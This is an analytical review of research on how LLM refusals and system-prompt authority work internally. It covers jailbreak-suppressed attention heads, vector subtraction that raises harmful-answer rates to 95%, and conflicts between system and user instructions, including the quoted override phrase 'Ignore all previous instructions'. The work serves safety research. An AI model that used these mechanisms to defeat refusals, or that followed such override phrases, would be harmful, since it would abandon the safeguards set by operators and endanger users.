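This isn't conclusive because the autoencoder doesn't output negative values. In the last row, an offset of −6 leaves only 2 for the second intervention to remove. The test would distinguish an offset from a gain if the suffix left the refusal feature well above zero.

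### What survives an attack

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for parts of the model that stay active during an attack. They used several classes of jailbreak on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, and kept only pairs of prompts where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version. About 10,000 attempts yielded 176 such pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

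In each model, about 20 attention heads that had supported refusal became less active under attack. Most were in the first few layers. A similar number of heads, mostly in middle layers, became more active.

Subtracting a fixed vector from the outputs of eight of the suppressed heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2. Doing the same to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% in Llama 3 and 10% in Llama 2. This shows that subtracting a vector at a few heads is enough to prevent refusal, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks have the same effect on those heads.

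The better evidence comes from splitting each head's output by source. Yin, Han and Li defined the contribution of token k as

z_k = A_k · (p_k − μ) / σ

where A_k is the attention weight on that token and p_k is the value the head would copy from it along the refusal direction. The constants μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless requests. Text with an ordinary value therefore contributes zero, even if it takes a lot of attention.

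In the suppressed heads, the attack text had a median contribution of about −1.5, so its values must have been below the usual harmless level, μ. This is the most direct evidence here of an opposing offset, but it depends on the choice of baseline. If μ is 3 and the attack text has a value of 1, its contribution is negative even though it adds a positive amount measured from zero.

The attacks probably also reduced the gain on the request. During attacks, the median contribution of the request's tokens was within 0.15 of zero. But Yin, Han and Li chose these heads because their outputs on plain harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half. If the two sets of outputs follow bell curves with equal spread, their means differ by at least 1.35 standard deviations. Unless most of that difference came from the formatting tokens, the request's contribution must have shrunk during attacks.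 The attack text would then have had both an additive and a multiplicative effect, as the normalization view predicts.

The same analysis makes it less clear that the model still represents the request's harm. In the heads that became more active, the attack text contributed about +1.5 and the request again contributed close to zero. These heads may be responding to suspicious features of the attack text rather than to the harmful request. Placing harmless requests in the same attack text would help show which one they respond to.

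These signals are useful for detection either way. A detector that reads activations in Llama 3 8B averaged 0.888 across ten datasets, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained for the task. The detector uses a wider set of components than these two groups of heads.

### Components that write against refusal

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks that exploit a model's tendency to continue text. They found that some attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B supported refusal and others supported continuing the text.

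On one benchmark, the attack succeeded in 26% of attempts against Llama 2. Multiplying the outputs of three refusal-supporting heads by five lowered this to 16%, while doing the same to three continuation-supporting heads raised it to 63%. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a balance between opposing contributions. The experiment doesn't show whether the jailbreak strengthens continuation, weakens refusal or does both.

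In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case of opposition in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a classifier to estimate from an activation how likely the model was to refuse. In several poorly protected models, the estimate rose during the reasoning, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-protected models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

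The outputs of a small group of attention heads worked against refusal at that point. In versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B trained on another model's reasoning, removing the 3% of heads with the strongest effect brought attack success below 10%. Before the removal, it was about 32% in both models on one benchmark.

These heads fit an opposing push better than a loss of attention to the request. But the drop also occurs on plain harmful requests, so it is a weakness of these models even without a jailbreak. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

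An attention head that pushes against refusal can apply either an offset or a gain. It applies an offset if it always writes −4 along the refusal axis, and a gain of 0.5 if it reads the refusal feature and writes back −0.5 times its value. If a harmful request starts at 8, either kind of head writes −4, and removing it restores the original signal.

Yin, Leong and colleagues report that the drop occurs on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Either a gain or a fixed shift in the log-odds could produce this pattern, because their refusal score is a probability. A log-odds shift of −4.4 lowers a probability of 90% to 10%, but it lowers a probability of 5% to less than 0.1%, a change that would be almost invisible on a graph.

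## What refusal rates can and cannot reveal

Measuring activations requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't offer for their most capable models. Refusal rates are much easier to get, since anyone who can send a model requests can count how many it refuses. These rates can show whether a system prompt makes a model more cautious in general or better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. However, it isn't safe to infer an offset from greater caution or a gain from better discrimination.

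### Caution and discrimination

If a system prompt raises the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses from 79% to 85%, the model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may be refusing more requests of both kinds. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities using the hit rate H (the share of unsafe requests refused) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of safe requests refused).

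The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from request to request, following one bell curve for safe requests and another for unsafe ones. In the simplest version, both curves have the same standard deviation. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

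d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose the evidence is centred on 0 for safe requests and 2.4 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1.6. The first row of the table shows the resulting refusal rates. The other rows show two ways to raise the refusal rate on unsafe requests to 85%.

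| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 79% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| More cautious | 85% | 8.9% | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| Better at discriminating | 85% | 3.2% | 2.9 | 0.4 |

### What system prompts do to refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote eight families of system prompts, including ones that told the model to refuse unsafe requests, answer directly, ask for clarification or rely on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague refusal prompt was "Be safety-first when responding", while clearer ones stated conditions for refusing or added instructions for uncertain cases. Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

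The table gives partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| | Criterion | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |

All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts, with an average c of 0.30 under "refuse" prompts and 0.55 under "answer" prompts. At a d' of 2.4, these averages correspond to refusing 82% of unsafe requests and 6.7% of safe ones under "refuse" prompts, compared with 74% and 4.0% under "answer" prompts.

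Prompts that stated more clearly when to refuse also made models more cautious, lowering the criterion c from 0.51 to 0.36. Sensitivity (d') stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, so the models apparently got no better at telling which requests to refuse.

Partial η² exaggerates the contrast between d' and c because estimates of d' are about twice as noisy as estimates of c. The formula for c halves the errors in z(H) and z(FA). The clearest difference in d' was between "answer" prompts (2.46) and "evidence" prompts (2.25). This difference of 0.21 is equivalent to moving z(H) and z(FA) by about 0.1 each in opposite directions. The difference in c between "refuse" and "answer" prompts is equivalent to moving both by 0.25 in the same direction, so by this comparison the effect on c is about two and a half times as large.

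There is less evidence for the three frontier models, which received only 28 to 30 requests each. All the models shared a set of 28 requests, eight of them unsafe, so changing the answer to one unsafe request moves the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points, more than the typical difference between "refuse" and "answer" prompts. But the ten open models show the same pattern on their own, with a partial η² of 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for discriminability.

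Llama 3.1 8B, used as an automated judge, labelled the responses. It agreed with a human rater on 68.6% of 105 responses, and most disagreements involved replies that offered a safe alternative. The analysis also counts clarifying questions, about a third of all responses, as non-refusals. A prompt that turned refusals into questions would therefore raise c even if it made the model no more willing to help.

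### Why a lower criterion doesn't prove an offset

Suppose a system prompt changes the evidence x to g·x + b, and the model refuses when the result exceeds a threshold k. If g is positive, the model refuses whenever

x > (k − b)/g

Refusals depend only on (k − b)/g, so we cannot use them to determine g, b and k separately. In the example, k is 1.6. Adding 0.25 to the evidence has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 1.35. So does multiplying the evidence by 1.185, because 1.6/1.185 is 1.35. All three changes produce the hit rate and false-alarm rate in the "more cautious" row of the first table. The shift that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured could therefore come from an offset, a gain or a change in the threshold itself.

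The gain in this example leaves d' unchanged because it multiplies the noise as well as the signal. Noise here is anything, such as wording, that makes equally harmful requests produce different amounts of evidence. A gain changes d' only if it acts before some of the noise enters. If the system prompt multiplied only the harm signal by 1.185, the mean evidence for unsafe requests would rise to 2.84 while the spread stayed at 1. The model would then refuse 89% of unsafe requests and still only 5.5% of safe ones, so d' would rise to 2.84 and c would fall to 0.18.

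A stable d' is thus evidence against a gain applied early in the model to the harm signal alone, but not against a gain on the refusal feature if that feature already includes the effects of wording.

Psychologists face the same problem with people. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) disputes the common assumption that a real change in perception must alter d'. If an illusion made every line look slightly longer, people would call more of both the short and the long lines "long". This would look like a change in c, even though the illusion had changed how the lines appeared.

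Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, is a known gain we can use for comparison. The model divides its output scores by the temperature before it samples a token, so the scaling happens before sampling adds noise. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models in 168,000 trials to see whether temperature only shifts the criterion. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also made the models more sensitive in telling their correct answers from incorrect ones. Under the argument about noise, sensitivity should have fallen, because higher temperatures shrink the scores. But temperature also changes which answers the model gives, so these results don't isolate the effect of a gain.

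### Requests of graded harm

Sorting requests into only safe and unsafe discards information. If requests are graded into several levels of harm, researchers can plot the refusal rate against the level and measure the crossing point, where the model refuses half the time, and the slope, which is how quickly refusals increase with harm.

Suppose the evidence equals the level of harm plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.5. The table shows refusal rates before and after three possible changes.

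| Level of harm | Before | Add 0.7 | Multiply signal and noise by 1.25 | Multiply signal only by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 7% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| 3 | 31% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 93% | 99% | 99% | 99.7% |

All three changes lower the crossing point from 3.5 to 2.8, but only the last one makes the curve steeper. Graded requests can therefore reveal an early gain, but they still can't distinguish a late gain from an offset. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* describes a similar limit in animal experiments, where a sideways shift of a single curve could come from perception or from the decision.

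*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals, using 300 requests on ten topics at five levels of harm. Researchers could reuse these requests on a model with and without a system prompt, although the five levels may not be equally far apart.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a scale with more regular steps for a different decision, whether to take an action. One question might ask whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and another might ask the same about a dangerously wet one. A rule scores each action from −3 to 3 by how much closer it brings the situation to normal. The researchers then fitted

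P(Yes) = σ(a(x − τ))

where x is the score, a is the slope, τ is the crossing point and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A positive τ means that the model says "Yes" less often than the rule would.

They added a vector to steer four models towards acting, then trained an unsteered copy of each to imitate the steered one. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers.

| | Slope: original | Copy of steered model | Trained on answers | Crossing point: original | Copy of steered model | Trained on answers |
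|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Imitating the steered model moved the crossing point without significantly changing the slope, while training on the answers changed both. We would expect the first result from an offset, but it doesn't prove there was one, because a late gain would also leave the slope unchanged.

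Across 44 models, Dong and colleagues also found that answers on the seven-level scale depended mainly on whether the score was negative. The rate of "Yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was nearly flat on either side. If models treat harm this way, grading requests by harm will reveal little more than sorting them into two groups. Some of the shift in the copies also came from a preference for the word "Yes", since most of it reversed when the researchers reworded the questions so that "No" meant acting.

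### Graded answers instead of refusals

Recording the log-odds of a model's answer solves part of the problem. Suppose a model favours one answer with log-odds of 0.5 on one request and 2 on another. Adding an offset of 1 gives 1.5 and 3, while multiplying by a gain of 3 gives 1.5 and 6. The most probable answer is the same in every case, so counting answers would miss both changes.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used log-odds to study post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or by AI. The prompts gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. By Bayes' rule, raising the share from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI" for every text, just as a change in the prior adds a constant in the belief model of Bigelow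 and colleagues.

In base models, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.18 to 1.40, depending on the model. The increase was nearly the same for every text, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.33, so one sentence in the prompt acted much like a constant offset. In five of the six post-trained models, the average increase was 3.67 to 10.93, and it varied much more between texts.

A gain could explain part of this difference. The post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation was 0.61 to 2.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in base models. If post-training multiplied all log-odds by 5, an increase of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would become an increase of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The sentence would still act like an offset, on a larger scale. But in five of the six families, the increase also grew relative to the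 spread between texts, so a single gain applied to all log-odds can't explain the whole difference.

The same study shows why the d' of a model's answers shouldn't be taken as a measure of what the model represents. On textbook summaries, simple classifiers that read the activations had a median d' of 3.70, while the post-trained models' answers to the same prompt had a d' between −0.49 and 0.68. (A negative d' means that a model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.) Across all the texts, post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average.

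To find out where this happened, Laubrock swapped activations between each of two base models and its version after the first stage of post-training. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the text had no effect, but swapping those at the question and answer cue after it transferred the difference. Post-training had therefore changed how the models used the information. Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise caution that their d' describes refusals, not a model's ability to recognize harm. A system prompt could change what a model recognizes without changing the d' of its refusals, or the reverse.

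### Curves that shift sideways

Dose-response curves are similarly ambiguous. They plot how often a model shows a behaviour against the strength of a steering vector, and researchers can compare the curves from two settings to see what the setting changed.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. The curve's position depends on the prompt. In tests on real language models, the curves were mostly S-shaped too. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When steering is weak, this effect grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the effect.

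When a steering vector is added at very high strength, normalization leaves only the vector's direction, and the output stops depending on the prompt. The model would then refuse safe and unsafe requests equally often, giving a d' of 0. Since a large enough additive offset can reduce d' to 0, a change in d' doesn't prove that the intervention was multiplicative.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares curves of effect against strength for the same steering vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works through a task in steps and uses tools. Researchers usually compare two settings by dividing the vector's effect in one by its effect in the other at a single strength. In one experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, this ratio was 10 at a low strength and 0.84 at the highest. In all five experiments in the main comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths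 and below 1 at others, so a ratio from a single strength doesn't measure a gain, even if it looks like one.

A sideways shift described the change better than a vertical rescaling in all five experiments, or in four under a stricter rule about which strengths to include. The direction of the shift differed between models. Gemma 3 12B, which Pinto added later, reached half the full effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Llama 3.1 8B needed 21% more strength than in chat, although this increase was not statistically clear under the stricter rule.

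A sideways shift can come from an offset or from an input gain. Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour are s·m + B, where m is the steering strength. An offset changes B, which moves the whole curve by a fixed number of units. An input gain multiplies s, which divides the strength needed to reach each level of behaviour by the same factor. Contrast gain in visual cortex works the same way. The table shows the strength needed to reach three levels of behaviour.

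| Behaviour appears in | Chat | Agent, with an offset | Agent, with an input gain of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of replies | 8 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 50% of replies | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 75% of replies | 12 | 10 | 9.6 |

The offset and the gain give identical midpoints, so researchers have to compare the shift at other levels. With the offset, the shift is always 2 units, while with the gain it grows from 1.6 to 2.4. In three of Pinto's five experiments, the shift differed between the 25% and 75% levels, which counts against a pure offset. In Llama, the shift was about 1.25 units at the 10% level and 0.78 at the 90% level. A pure input gain doesn't fit those values either, because it would make the shift larger at higher strengths. A mixture of the two could fit, but the uncertainty ranges for the two levels overlap.

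Pinto also checked whether normalization could explain the shifts. Residual vectors were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all five experiments, so a steering vector of fixed length should have had more influence there. Every model should then have needed less steering strength, but Llama needed more, so differences in residual vector length can't explain all the shifts.

### Following a criterion shift into the activations

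Combining refusal rates with internal measurements can narrow down the explanation. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to requests that had nothing to do with images. They tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The image clearly changed the refusal threshold, c, in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. In Qwen3-VL 2B, refusals rose from 40% to 74% for harmless requests and from 90% to 97% for harmful ones. In 16 of the 22 settings, c changed more than d', which measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

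In another test, the researchers added neutral text before the request instead of adding an image. If added text weakens the harm signal before other noise enters, as the normalization view allows, d' should fall. It fell in 14 of the 22 settings, but the average change was only about −0.08.

In most settings, the image came after the request, so it couldn't change the activations at the request's tokens, yet refusals still changed. The image must therefore have changed the activations at later tokens, perhaps by adding something to them or by changing how much was copied to them from the request.

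To test the first possibility, Zhang and colleagues measured the average change that the image caused in Qwen3-VL 8B's activations at the last token before the reply. The image had raised refusals from 44 to 81 out of 100 harmless requests. Adding the average change to the activations for the same requests without an image raised refusals to 65, and subtracting it when the image was present lowered them to 64. Random vectors of the same length had little effect.

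Adding one constant vector at one token reproduced about half of the image's effect. But like any average change, this vector may include the effect of a gain. Harmful requests couldn't help test for a gain, because the model already refused 97 of 100 of them without the image, so the refusal rate had almost no room to increase.

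## Why some instructions are easier to override than others

Language models can follow a system prompt almost perfectly until a user asks for something that conflicts with it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as responding in JSON and responding in plain English. When the prompt contained only one instruction from a pair, each of the eight models they tested followed it at least 94% of the time. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's message, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models, with Llama 3.1 8B the lowest. Since all eight models could follow the instructions when there was no conflict, the differences between them come from how they handle the conflict.

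Older models had the same weakness. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time, but followed the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time on average when the user contradicted it. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to short system prompts raised the rate from 47% to 64% in GPT-4o, but only from 10% to 12% in Qwen2.5 7B.

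A low rate of following the system prompt can come from errors in writing the response, not just from the user's instruction overriding it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tested conflicts between two whole tasks, and six recent models produced exactly the response that the system prompt called for in only 10% to 55% of cases. But in eight of nine models, errors in writing the response were the largest group of failures. In Qwen3.5 9B, they accounted for 81% of failures, while choosing the wrong task accounted for 12%.

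### What the instruction asks for and where it appears

Some instructions are weak because they go against a model's defaults. Geng and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the user's message without saying which had priority. All six models favoured lowercase over capitals, long replies over short ones when the limit was in sentences, and leaving out listed keywords over including them. For many pairs, a model followed one instruction more than three times as often as the other. An instruction in the system prompt to use capitals therefore has to overcome the model's default as well as the user's conflicting instruction.

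Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the content and wording of two conflicting instructions are often enough to predict which one the model will follow. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier given only the pair of instructions in conflict, which one was in the system prompt and how each message was phrased had a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The order of conflicting instructions also affects which one a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of the instructions fixed and changed only how they presented it to 14 open models. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When each instruction had its own message, the first one's share was 20 to 61 percentage points lower.

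A system prompt usually comes first and in its own message, which makes it easier to override in many models. Qwen 3 models followed a policy placed there in 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines, and Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The rate was 63% for gpt-oss-20b and 76% for gpt-oss-120b, but these figures exclude replies in which the model took no action, which happened often. Including those replies lowers the rates to 35% and 51%.

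Message boundaries complicate one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results. To isolate the effect of the system role, they also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt 29 points less often than it followed the first instruction in the user's message, which they classify as "anti-hierarchy" behaviour. But the second setup also removes the boundary between the instructions, and putting both in a single message favoured the first line in every model that Laddha and colleagues tested. Llama wasn't one of those models, but some of the 29 points may come from the message boundary instead of the system role.

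Laddha and colleagues compared the two roles more closely by sending the same policy at the start of the conversation, either as a real system message or as a labelled user message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the system message did worse than the user message in every model, by 6 to 49 points. The role may not be the cause, since the system message also contains the tool descriptions.

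Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest that position itself gives text authority. They trained classifiers to read from gpt-oss-20b's activations which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The earliest text in a prompt registered as system text even without markers, while a properly marked system prompt that began 100 tokens in hardly registered as system text (about 5%). In 160 conflicts, the classifiers' readings predicted whether the model would follow the user with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of tokens predicted this with an AUC of only 0.59.

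Laddha and colleagues found that models followed a policy more often when it came after the competing line than when it came before. The difference was 12 to 20 percentage points in the gpt-oss models and 20 to 48 in Qwen 3. If early text has more authority, moving the policy to the end should have weakened it, so recent text must have an advantage of its own, which was larger in these tests.

### Reading and changing the outcome

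The model's activations carry more information about which instruction wins than the prompt's wording does. In Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted the winner from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt with a balanced accuracy of 97%, 17 points higher than from the wording and content alone. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found similar information in the same model by about layer 10.

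Zeng also measured how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through the attention heads, to the score of the first output token. In 26% of system-user conflicts, the two instructions pushed this score in opposite directions, and the system prompt contributed more in only 11% of those cases. For comparison, Zeng placed both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority. These instructions pushed in opposite directions less often (16%), but the majority's instruction contributed more in 72% of those cases. The model therefore seems to register conflicts with the system prompt but give the system prompt little weight. These totals show which side contributed more, but not whether the user's text had weakened the system prompt's contribution.

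To test whether they could change which instruction won, Balp-Straffon and colleagues took the directions that best predicted the winner in each of four conflicts, averaged them and added the result at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. Among coherent replies, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. They tested each conflict both ways round, and compliance stayed near zero in two of the eight combinations. Some of the compliant replies also followed the system prompt only superficially. One avoided the past tense, as required, by using the future tense instead of the present.

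The direction that best separated the two outcomes was nearly useless for steering, reaching only 16%, so a direction can predict the outcome well without having much influence on it.

The vector's success doesn't show that the user's instruction had applied an opposite offset. Compliance also reached 52% when the researchers set the activation's value along the same direction to a fixed number, which is not a pure offset.

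Zeng also tried steering with a vector from the majority-versus-minority prompts. It shortened replies whether the system prompt or the user asked for a short answer. Zeng interprets this to mean that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. But a vector that only shortens replies would have had the same effect, and a random vector also had some effect.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where an intervention can stop an override. Their system prompt restricted the model to questions about one company's products, and other text told the model to abandon that role. When the model abandoned it, the researchers reran the model and, one layer at a time, replaced the activation at the last prompt token with the average activation from runs where the model had resisted.

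In Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, this had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. In all five models tested, the most effective layer was 63% to 91% of the way through, even though in Qwen3 4B a classifier could detect the overriding text from the first layer. Replacing only the attention output or only the feed-forward output of layer 24 worked in just 21% of cases, so earlier layers must have built up most of the signal. Layer 24 is therefore a good place to change the outcome, but probably not where the model determines it.

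These results seem to conflict with the successful steering at layer 12 of Llama, which is just over a third of the way through the model. One likely reason for the difference is that Wen and colleagues changed only one token, so later layers could copy the original information back from the other tokens. A vector applied throughout the reply would counteract this copying each time.

Wen and colleagues also provide some evidence that the override involves more than one feature axis. In Qwen3 4B, changing the activation along one direction stopped 33% of overrides, changing it along eight directions stopped 81%, and changing the whole activation stopped 90.5%. Describing the override as a single gain and offset on one axis would therefore leave out much of the effect. The result may not apply widely, because the intervention worked in only about 12% of cases on more varied attacks and was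 weaker in reasoning models and agents.

### A margin for refusing

A simple model can show how offsets and gains would make some instructions easier to override. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Suppose a model refuses when its margin is above zero:

margin = evidence from the request + push from the system prompt − threshold

If these values are 8, 1 and 5 for a harmful request, the margin is 4. The table shows how three kinds of jailbreak change the margin and how much doubling the system prompt's push would help.

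| | Margin | Margin with twice the system prompt's push |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 4 | 5 |
| Jailbreak subtracts 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Jailbreak halves the request's evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Jailbreak halves the evidence and the push | −0.5 | 0 |

Strengthening the system prompt adds 1 to the margin, or only 0.5 if the jailbreak also weakens the system prompt. A jailbreak could do this by taking attention away from all the earlier text. The operator would then need to more than double the system prompt's push to restore the refusal.

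The harmful request starts with a large margin because the model's training supplies most of the evidence for refusing. When an airline forbids its chatbot to discuss the weather, training supplies none, since nothing about a weather question suggests refusing. If the system prompt's push is 6, the margin is 0 + 6 − 5 = 1. Subtracting 3 lowers the margin to −2, and so does halving the push to 3.

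Rules that come only from the operator should therefore be easier to override than rules that training also reinforces, whichever mechanism the jailbreak uses. This fits OpenAI's finding that the gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini at following system messages but not at resisting known jailbreaks.

When the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions, the model follows the one with the stronger effect on its activations. If the system prompt's effect is 4 and the user's is 6, the model follows the user, and it still does if both effects are halved. Weakening both instructions by the same factor therefore can't change which one the model follows, though it can end a refusal, which depends on a fixed threshold.

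### Testing the predictions

The effects of two jailbreaks should add if jailbreaks work by offsets and multiply if they work by shared gains. If the effects multiply, the second jailbreak should weaken the instruction's effect by less than the first does.

| | Margin with one jailbreak | Margin with two | Cost of the first | Cost of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each subtracts 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
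| Each halves the evidence and the push | −0.5 | −2.75 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

None of these studies tests this prediction directly. Oyama and colleagues found that the effects of two prompt edits are nearly additive, but that finding concerned the log-probabilities of ordinary text, not refusals.

The experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, which combined five phrasings of the system prompt with five phrasings of the user's message, come closer. In the two Llama models, a user message beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" lowered compliance to 2% or less, however forceful the system prompt was. A gain near zero could explain why the system prompt's phrasing no longer seems to matter, but so could an offset, because a fixed shift in the log-odds barely changes a rate that is already close to zero.

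Models that avoid such extremes would provide a better test. When the user's message was plain, an authoritative system prompt raised compliance in gpt-oss-20b by 27 points over a plain system prompt. If the system prompt's phrasing shifts the log-odds of compliance by the same amount however the user's message is phrased, the two effects add. A shift that shrinks as the user's phrasing gets more forceful would suggest a loss of gain.

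Long competing text should weaken an instruction most when the instruction depends on its share of attention, but existing tests only partly address this. Geng and colleagues expanded both the instructions and the task into long, detailed prompts, and compliance stayed similar overall. When Laddha and colleagues embedded each conflicting instruction in realistic text, gpt-oss models followed the system prompt 15 to 30 points less often, while Qwen models followed it more often in some cases and less often in others. The number of instructions in a prompt also had no consistent effect.

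These results are evidence against a large, universal effect of length. They are weaker evidence against the attention account, because lengthening both sides may weaken both instructions about equally, in which case the model would still follow the same one.

More attention to an instruction is also not always better. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that models solving maths problems under an extra constraint attended more to the constraint in failed attempts than in successful ones. The constraint may have drawn attention away from the problem, as competition for attention would predict. The models may also have returned to the constraint because their attempts were already going wrong.

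A better test would keep both instructions fixed, add neutral text of different lengths, and measure compliance along with each instruction's attention share. It should also include a steering vector that has the same effect as the system prompt when there is no extra text. A vector added to every token doesn't compete for attention, so extra text should weaken the system prompt much more than the vector. If both weaken equally, attention share is probably not the reason the system prompt loses influence.

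### Explanations from training

A user's instruction can override the system prompt without weakening it. If training has rewarded a model for doing what users ask, the user's instruction may simply have a larger push than the system prompt, as with the 6 and 4 above. Differences between model families suggest that training matters a good deal. The larger gpt-oss model, trained to prioritize system messages over user messages, followed a policy sent first in 76% of decided conflicts, compared with 35% to 37% for Qwen3.5 122B, a model of similar size. The two models also use different chat formats, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

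Training a model on some kinds of conflict between instructions doesn't always help it with other kinds. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of conflict, and it improved inconsistently on two others. Training results also can't show how instructions combine inside the model, because training could strengthen a system prompt either by enlarging the offset it adds or by increasing the weight attention heads give it.

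Another explanation applies to refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers. The two versions' predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. ("Shallow" here refers to the position in the reply, not to how few layers a safety prompt appears to change.)

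The first words of a reply can be enough to determine the rest of it. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but this fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". If safety training mainly teaches a model to begin with such words, anything that changes how the reply begins can undo the refusal. Even a small offset or loss of gain could then have a large effect if it acts just before the reply starts.

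*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why training has this effect. Once a refusal has begun, a base model already gives a high probability to the words that continue it, so it learns little from those later words. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The value of 1 − p is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only 0.05 for one with a probability of 95%.

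The proof assumes that p gets close to 1 later in the reply. In the two base models measured, p levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave about half the maximum push. Some of that push may cancel out over many examples, since different refusals use different words. The theory probably explains part of the pattern, but the measurements don't support its strict form.

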